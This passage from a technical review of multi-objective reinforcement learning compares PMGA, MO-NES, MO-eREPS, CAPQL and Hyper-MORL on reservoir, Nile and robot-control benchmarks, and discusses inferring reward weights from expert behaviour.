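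| MOFQI | – | 0.1870 | 10,000 | – | 0.0540 | 20,000 |
| Reference | 0.0721 | – | – | 0.7192 | – | – |

PMGA has the best hypervolume and the lowest loss in both versions. With two objectives it reaches 86% of the reference hypervolume, slightly more than PFA's 83%. Its larger advantage is that it needs fewer rollouts, particularly with three objectives, where PFA needs more than five times as many. The article overstates one gap when it says that SMS-EMOA used more than ten times PMGA's samples, since the table gives about nine times with two objectives and eight with three.

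### Weighing the reservoir results

Parisi and colleagues leave the single-objective searches that fix the ends of PMGA's curve out of its rollout count, but they include PFA's initial single-objective search in its count. They argue that the ends are needed anyway to set the utopia and antiutopia points. They also gave the rival methods starting policies modelled on known good ones.

The omission probably doesn't change the ranking. With two objectives, REPS used about 750 rollouts for each set of weights and RA about 1,200 for each search. At those rates, two extra searches would add 1,500 to 2,400 rollouts to PMGA's total, but its lead over PFA is about 11,500. With three objectives, the lead is far larger.

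The MOFQI row is harder to compare. Parisi and colleagues copied its results from an earlier paper instead of running it again. They list 10,000 "rollouts" for it, but these seem to be single time steps. They describe 10,000 samples and a dataset of 50,000 tuples, which fits MOFQI's practice of making several copies of each one-step record. PMGA's 16,250 rollouts had 30 steps each, or 487,500 steps. MOFQI had by far the highest loss, but if this reading is right, it also used about a fiftieth of PMGA's data, not the three-fifths that the rollout counts suggest.

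How large PMGA's lead is depends on the paper. These are the three-objective losses from all three:

| | First 2014 paper | 2014 comparison | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test episodes per policy | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| RA | 0.0123 | 0.0218 | 0.0207 |
| PFA | 0.0162 | 0.0224 | 0.0210 |
| PMGA | – | 0.0216 | 0.0116 |

RA's loss of 0.0123 in the first paper nearly equals PMGA's best result, but it is probably too low. The two 2014 papers report identical iteration counts for RA and PFA, down to the decimals, so they seem to describe the same learning runs. However, Parisi and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes in the first paper and 10,000 in the second. The loss counts only the policy that scores best for each weight. When scores are noisy, that policy's score is often too high by chance, so a short test tends to understate the loss. Both algorithms' losses were higher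 in the longer test, with two objectives and with three.

On the longer test, the three algorithms were practically tied with three objectives. PMGA's loss fell by almost half in 2016, while the other two algorithms' losses hardly changed. By then the group had cut the learned values in PMGA's map from 15 to six, let PMGA adjust how random the policy is, and moved the antiutopia point. They don't say which change helped. The test may also have favoured PMGA a little, since they evaluated its frontier at 2,000 points, while RA returned 137 policies on average and so had fewer chances of a lucky score.

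The two-objective result is steadier. PMGA's loss was 0.0826 in the 2014 comparison and 0.0772 in 2016, and both times it beat RA and PFA. (The 2015 paper used the plain utopia distance and claimed only that PMGA's frontier was "comparable" to the others.)

### Learning a distribution instead of a curve

Parisi and Pirotta soon proposed two successors to PMGA in a 2017 *Neurocomputing* article, written with Jan Peters of the Technische Universität Darmstadt and without Restelli. They call PMGA promising but list several limitations, including the difficulty of designing the map and the need for a differentiable indicator. They also criticise PMGA for exploring by adding randomness to every action, which makes the gradient estimates noisy and could be dangerous on a real robot. An outside paper, *Directed Exploration in Black-Box Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, raises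 the same safety concern about policy-gradient methods in general.

The two new algorithms, MO-eREPS and MO-NES, replace the map φ with a probability distribution over policy parameters, p(θ | ω). Learning adjusts ω, the numbers that determine the distribution's shape, to maximise the average score of the policies drawn from it:

maximise over ω:  E[ I(J(θ)) ],  θ drawn from p(θ | ω).

Each round has four steps:

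1. Draw a batch of policies from the distribution.
2. Run episodes with each policy to estimate its returns.
3. Score each policy with the indicator.
4. Change ω so that high-scoring policies become more likely.

The last step uses the scores but not their derivatives, so hypervolume can serve as the indicator. Each policy's score is the amount it adds to the hypervolume of its batch, and dominated policies get a penalty of 0.1. A policy's score now depends on the others in the batch, and therefore on ω, so the problem differs slightly from the one in the formula. The updates ignore that dependence.

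MO-eREPS and MO-NES update ω differently. MO-eREPS weights each policy by exp(I/η) and fits a new distribution to the weighted policies. A limit on how far the distribution may move in one round determines η. MO-NES follows the natural gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each part of ω affects the distribution. This adjustment has an exact formula for a Gaussian distribution.

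Both can also reuse policies from earlier rounds. A policy drawn from an old distribution may be more or less likely under the current one, so they weight it by

w = p(θ | ω) / Σⱼ αⱼ p(θ | ωⱼ),

where ωⱼ describes the distribution of round j and αⱼ is the share of policies that came from it. On the two-objective reservoir, reuse cut MO-eREPS from 133,000 episodes to 42,000 and MO-NES from 82,000 to 45,000, with slightly higher hypervolume for both. PMGA can't use this technique as it stands, because it has no distribution over policies.

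PMGA still did best on the two-objective reservoir, with a hypervolume of 0.4263, against 0.4199 for MO-NES and 0.4179 for MO-eREPS. It needed only 16,000 episodes. The reference hypervolume on this scale is 0.4955. The article rescales the returns, but PMGA again reaches 86% of the reference, so these results probably come from the 2016 runs. With three objectives, MO-NES did best at 0.6779, followed by MO-eREPS at 0.6763 and PMGA at 0.6701.

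Parisi and colleagues describe MO-NES and PMGA as equally efficient with three objectives, at about 62,000 episodes each. But the new algorithms, including MO-NES, ran episodes of 100 steps, while PMGA's had 30 if its results do come from the 2016 runs. In that case, MO-NES used more than three times as many simulated steps as PMGA with three objectives, and about nine times as many with two.

The new algorithms had a clearer advantage on a regulator with five objectives, where each method could use up to a million episodes. MO-NES reached a hypervolume of 0.3585 after 540,000 episodes and MO-eREPS reached 0.3511 after 620,000. PMGA reached 0.3391 after the full million, still ahead of SMS-EMOA (0.3023), RA (0.2778) and PFA (0.1687). Its map had 75 parameters to learn, although the policy itself had only five.

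The third task was a simulated game of tetherball, in which a robot arm hits a ball that hangs from a pole. One objective rewards smooth movement and the other a fast ball. The policy has 30 parameters, which fix the whole stroke in advance. PMGA can't be used here, because it learns from random variation in single actions and this policy has none. MO-eREPS reached a hypervolume of 0.7983 after 1,600 episodes, while REPS with weighted sums reached 0.6869 after 10,000. MO-NES came last with 0.5879. The team attributes MO-eREPS's advantage over MO-NES to its mixture of eight Gaussians, which can follow a curved set of good policies better than MO-NES's single Gaussian.

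A distribution is also less convenient for the decision-maker than a curve. With PMGA, changing t slightly gives a slightly different compromise, whereas the new algorithms require someone to draw policies, test them and discard the dominated ones. In the tetherball game, only about 15% of the policies that MO-eREPS drew after learning were non-dominated, but more than 60% were when Parisi and colleagues allowed a 5% tolerance on the objectives.

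## Later theory and tests by other researchers

Parisi and colleagues noted in 2016 that weighted sums miss little of the frontier when the agent may choose at random. Suppose one policy has returns of (10, 0) and another (0, 10). An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to pick one of them has expected returns of (5, 5), and biased coins give every other point on the line between the two. Such mixtures fill in any concave part of the frontier, so it becomes convex and every point on it maximises some weighted sum.

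### Convex frontiers and their corners

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a coin toss between policies isn't necessary. They proved that in problems with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below one and no fixed end, the return vectors of all stationary policies form a convex set. A stationary policy chooses actions, possibly at random, by looking only at the current state. Lu and colleagues write that researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade. Among the works they cite for that belief is *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), which has Restelli among its 18 authors.

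The theorem also follows from an older result about constrained decision problems. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Each return is a weighted sum of these counts,

Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

so averaging the counts of two policies averages their returns. A single stationary policy produces the averaged counts. In state s, it takes action a with probability d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b).

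It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, but finding it that way can still be hard. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two states and two actions. In the first state the actions earn (1, 5) or (5, 1), and in the second they earn (10, 1) or (5, 2). Either action leaves the agent equally likely to be in either state next, and the discount factor is 0.5. For an agent that starts in the first state, the returns work out at 1.5 times its reward there plus 0.5 times its reward in the second state. The best policy then depends on the weights as follows:

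| Weight on the first objective | Returns of the best policy |
|---|---|
| below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

These three points are the corners of the frontier, and the straight edges between them make up the rest. An agent that always takes the first action in the second state and tosses a coin in the first state gets (9.5, 5), halfway along the longer edge. This policy is optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/2, and then it ties with every other policy on that edge. A search that tries many weights will therefore keep returning the corners.

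To get round this, Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness (the entropy of the policy's action probabilities) to every reward. The bonus rounds off the frontier, so that each set of weights has one best return vector, which changes smoothly with the weights. Their algorithm, CAPQL, beat earlier weighted-sum methods on four simulated robots. On one robot, a large bonus made learning faster and steadier but lowered the final returns. The researchers drew weights only from within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting (about 0.29 to 0.71 for two objectives), so they didn't test the ends of the frontier.

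The theorem doesn't fully justify using weighted sums for the problems that Restelli's group studied. It assumes that the policy can use any action probabilities in any state, but a policy of fixed form, like the group's reservoir policy, can't do this. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between two policies works with policies of any form, but it balances the objectives only on average. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter, who may want a good balance of cost and comfort over many trips or on every single trip. A dam will run only once over the coming decades, so a coin toss between a flood-only and an irrigation-only policy is a poor compromise, even if the average result is good. A decision-maker who rules out such coin tosses may still face a concave frontier.

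In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the weighted sum with the weighted Chebyshev criterion, which in its usual form minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can reach concave parts of the frontier. They prove that, for each set of weights, the number of samples needed to get within ε of a Pareto-stationary policy grows roughly as 1/ε². Nobody has proved a comparable result for PMGA. Pareto-stationarity is the same first-order condition that PFA's correction step tests, and a poor policy can also meet it.

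### MONES on a small dam

The tests by other researchers used MO-NES, the 2017 successor to PMGA, which they usually write as MONES. Hayes and colleagues made it the worked example in their guide, applying it to a simulated dam with flood and water-supply objectives. Each policy was a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. In each of 30 rounds, they drew 50 policies and ran each one ten times, for 15,000 episodes in all. Of the last 50 policies, 11 were non-dominated and 48 lay reasonably close to the frontier.

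Hayes and colleagues also ran the single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times with random weights, for 15,000 episodes each. Most of the results clustered around one point, with returns of −1.0 on flooding and −10.7 on water demand. They attribute the wider spread of MONES to its indicator, which rewards policies for being far from their neighbours. The clustering would also be expected if many weights lead to the same corner of the frontier. The test is weak evidence of independent success, since Restelli is a co-author and the problem closely resembles his group's own.

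### The Nile

Kontak (2024) ran a larger test in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Measuring the Performance of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning algorithms*. The thesis applied MONES to a simulation of the Nile with four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. Each month for 20 simulated years, the policy uses the month and the volume of water stored at each dam to set how much each dam releases. The objectives are to reduce irrigation deficits in Egypt and Sudan, generate hydropower in Ethiopia and keep the water at Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to produce power.

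The baseline was evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS), which improves a population of policies by selection and variation. It is a standard method in water management, and two of Restelli's early co-authors, Castelletti and Pianosi, helped develop it. Kontak trained MONES three times, using 34,560 simulated runs each time, and compared the best result with published EMODPS results from 50,000 runs.

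EMODPS performed far better than MONES. It found 222 non-dominated policies to MONES's 18, and when Kontak pooled the two sets, only one MONES policy remained non-dominated. The hypervolume was 2.03 for EMODPS and 0.32 for MONES, out of a maximum of 2.07. MONES did about as well on three objectives but generated far less hydropower, at best 3.852 terawatt-hours a year against 15.125. (The thesis also gives 3.852 as Egypt's best irrigation deficit, so one of the two figures may be a copying error, but its other measures also show weak hydropower.) The best EMODPS policy for power filled the Ethiopian reservoir before beginning seasonal releases. MONES released water seasonally from the start, and its search apparently never found the benefit of filling the reservoir first.

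Kontak tested a simplified form of the 2017 algorithm. The thesis takes MONES from the guide by Hayes and colleagues, who credit it to the 2017 article by Parisi, Pirotta and Peters. The central steps are the same, and Kontak used hypervolume as the indicator, like the original article. But neither the guide nor the thesis describes the reuse of earlier policies, which had nearly halved the number of episodes MO-NES needed on the group's reservoir. For simplicity, the guide also gives each network weight an independent Gaussian. Independent Gaussians can't represent weights that have to change together, as they generally do along a curve of compromises. Kontak followed the guide's network closely, so the independent Gaussians may have contributed to the narrow range of policies.

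The implementation may also have mattered. At first the network's outputs were so small that the simulation replaced every release with the legal minimum, and MONES learned nothing. Kontak fixed this by multiplying the outputs by 100. In a second Delft thesis, *Climate-Resilient Water Management via Reinforcement Learning* (Lukavičius, 2024), MONES reached 13.09 terawatt-hours, against 16.93 for EMODPS. The two theses used different water data, so they aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that MONES isn't bound to fail at hydropower. Lukavičius drew a new climate scenario for every run and found 15 policies, with a lower hypervolume than EMODPS. The hypervolume was still rising unevenly when training stopped, and Lukavičius thinks more training might have helped.

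Zuzanna Osika, who supervised both theses, then led a broader benchmark on the Nile. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared EMODPS with three newer learning methods, including CAPQL, but not with MONES or PMGA. The table shows the benchmark's averages over five runs alongside Kontak's result. The two studies scaled the objectives differently, so the percentages can be compared only within each study.

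| Study | Method | Hypervolume, share of EMODPS | Non-dominated policies | EMODPS policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontak | MONES | 16% | 18 | 222 |
| Osika and colleagues | GPI-LS | 68% | 41 | 327 |
| Osika and colleagues | PCN | 10% | 51 | 327 |
| Osika and colleagues | CAPQL | 1% | 9 | 327 |

The benchmark's text gives CAPQL's figure as 10–11%, but the hypervolumes in its table give 1%. By either figure, CAPQL, which Lu and colleagues built on their convexity theorem, did poorly here. GPI-LS also searches over weighted sums and did best of the three methods, so weighted sums alone can't explain the gap.

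The training budgets favoured EMODPS. Osika and colleagues gave the learning methods 200,000 monthly steps, or about 833 runs of 20 years, and EMODPS 20,000 policy evaluations. If each evaluation is one full run, EMODPS had 24 times as much simulated experience. The researchers chose these budgets because each method seemed to have converged by then, and they conclude that exploration and scale are the main obstacles. Their results make it seem less likely that MONES failed on the Nile only because of its own faults. They also show that success on a reservoir with one dam is weak evidence that a method will succeed on a river system with four.

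### One network for every compromise

PMGA's central idea, a function that turns a number into a policy, reappears more clearly in later work on robot control. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, name PMGA as an early method of this kind and note that nobody had applied such methods to neural-network policies with tens of thousands of parameters. Critics had doubted the approach because the function might need far more parameters than the policy, and because a single continuous family of policies might not be able to represent the whole frontier.

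Their algorithm, Hyper-MORL, uses a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the parameters of another network. Its input is a vector of weights ω, one for each objective, and its output is a policy:

θ = W f(ω) + b.

Here b is a base policy, f is a small network that turns the weights into d numbers, and the matrix W turns those into changes to the base policy. With d = 10, W and b together hold as many numbers as 11 separate policies. For a simulated walking robot whose policy has 11,150 parameters, that is 122,650 numbers, not counting f. An earlier evolutionary method had stored more than 1,000 separate policies for one task with three objectives.

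Training has two stages. Hyper-MORL spends the first 15% of its simulated steps on improving b for equal weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw several weight vectors at random (six for two objectives, 15 for three).
2. Generate a policy for each and run it.
3. Estimate the policy gradient of each policy's own weighted sum.
4. Use the chain rule to turn these gradients into one average update of W, b and f.

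Hyper-MORL aims to maximise the average of ω · J(θ) over all weights. Unlike PMGA's objective, this one has no term for the frontier's length, so Hyper-MORL needs no second derivatives or specially designed indicator. The drawback is that it returns to weighted sums. Shu and colleagues justify this with the convexity theorem of Lu and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't cover continuous states and actions, which Shu's robots have.

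Over nine runs per task, they compared Hyper-MORL with PG-MORL, which evolves a population of separate policies, and PD-MORL, which trains one network that takes the weights as an input. The table gives average hypervolumes.

| Task | Hyper-MORL | PG-MORL | PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.88 | 2.60 | 3.13 |
| Half-cheetah (×10⁶) | 5.53 | 5.75 | 5.89 |
| Walker (×10⁶) | 5.37 | 4.41 | 5.08 |
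| Ant (×10⁶) | 7.49 | 5.79 | 7.05 |
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁷) | 2.05 | 1.96 | 0.58 |
| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.32 | 4.69 | 1.66 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.58 | 3.31 | 1.14 |

Hyper-MORL came first on four of the seven tasks. Its lead over PG-MORL is clearest on the walker and the ant, but on the two hopper tasks it is no larger than the usual variation between runs. PD-MORL was trained for only 10 million simulated steps per task, compared with 12 to 120 million for the others, because it trained so slowly that Shu and colleagues considered equal budgets impractical.

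Hyper-MORL came last on the half-cheetah, where the results show the weakness of weighted sums. Many weights led to nearly the same corner of the frontier, and two similar sets of weights could give very different policies. Shu and colleagues attribute this to flat and concave parts of the frontier, and they leave other ways of combining the objectives to future work.

Their most useful finding for PMGA is that a simple map can work even for large policies. On the ant, Hyper-MORL beat PG-MORL even with d = 1, which allows only a straight line through parameter space. Parisi and colleagues had expected simple polynomial maps to become inadequate as policies grew. Three dimensions were enough for good results on the three-objective hopper. PG-MORL's policies for the same kind of task form several disconnected families, so a continuous family isn't the only good solution, but it can be good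 enough.

Shu and colleagues cite PMGA as a predecessor, so its influence on their work is documented. The hypernetwork has another source, as they also cite earlier uses of hypernetworks to learn Pareto sets in multi-task learning and combinatorial optimisation. There is less evidence that MOFQI influenced CAPQL. Both feed the weights into the value function, but Lu and colleagues credit that design to a 2019 paper by Abels and colleagues. *Rewarded soups* (2023), by Ramé and colleagues, interpolates between the parameters of networks fine-tuned on different rewards, which resembles a straight-line policy manifold. Shu and colleagues cite it only as an example of multi-objective learning and don't connect it with PMGA.

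### Inferring the weights from behaviour

Restelli and Pirotta also worked on the reverse problem of inferring how an expert weighs the objectives from the expert's behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (2016), Pirotta and Restelli start from the fact that an optimal policy has a zero gradient on the reward it maximises. If that reward is a weighted sum of objectives, they can estimate the weights by finding the ones that give the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients at the expert's policy parameters θ. The same minimisation defines PMGA's Pareto norm, which is the squared length of that shortest average.

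Suppose, for example, that raising a policy's only parameter would improve the first objective at a rate of 3 and worsen the second at a rate of 1. The two effects cancel when the objectives have weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so an expert who leaves the parameter alone appears to value a unit of the second objective three times as much as a unit of the first.

Most earlier methods had to find the best policy for one candidate reward after another. Pirotta and Restelli's method needs only the expert's recorded episodes, which can also be used to estimate θ if it is unknown. For weighted sums, they derive a faster version that computes the weights directly from the gradients. With 1,000 episodes of a five-dimensional regulator, the faster version took under two seconds, while the general version took between four minutes and an hour, depending on how it estimated the gradients.

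They also bound the error in the weights. Let ε be the largest error in any estimated gradient, and let ρ be the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape spanned by the estimated gradients. When ε is less than ρ, the distance between the true and estimated weights is at most

√(2 − 2√(1 − (ε/ρ)²)).

This is about 0.10 when ε is a tenth of ρ and 0.52 when ε is half of ρ. For comparison, two weight vectors are at most 1.41 apart. When the gradients nearly line up, ρ is small and even accurate estimates may not identify the weights.

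The bound assumes that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of the chosen objectives. If not, the method still returns the weights with the smallest gradient, and Pirotta and Restelli warn that the best policy for those weights may differ greatly from the expert's. Another difficulty is that a policy at a corner of the frontier is optimal for a range of weights. In the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, an expert with returns of (6.5, 8) could have placed any weight from 1/6 to 1/2 on the first objective, and more data on that behaviour alone could not narrow the range.

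Observing the expert while it is still learning may provide more information. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from a sequence of policies, assuming that each update follows the gradient. The direction of each step then provides information about the reward weights, even before the learner reaches an optimum.

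### Who chooses the trade-off

In their guide, Hayes and colleagues connect this research to the wider design of AI systems. They argue that engineers who combine several objectives into one reward are guessing at someone else's preferences, such as a government's in the case of a reservoir. They add that many people may find it unacceptable to combine moral and economic considerations into one number.

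Using a single reward also makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain. In their example, a household robot breaks a vase. An agent with one reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. Its owner could then judge whether the robot had misjudged the risk to the dog or given that risk too much weight.

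This benefit depends on accurate estimates, and Hayes and colleagues recommend retesting policies separately and thoroughly before choosing between them. For example, in the second Nile thesis, one EMODPS compromise policy that Lukavičius selected kept the water at the High Aswan Dam below the level needed to generate power for only two of 240 months in training, but for an average of 54 months across 100 climate scenarios.
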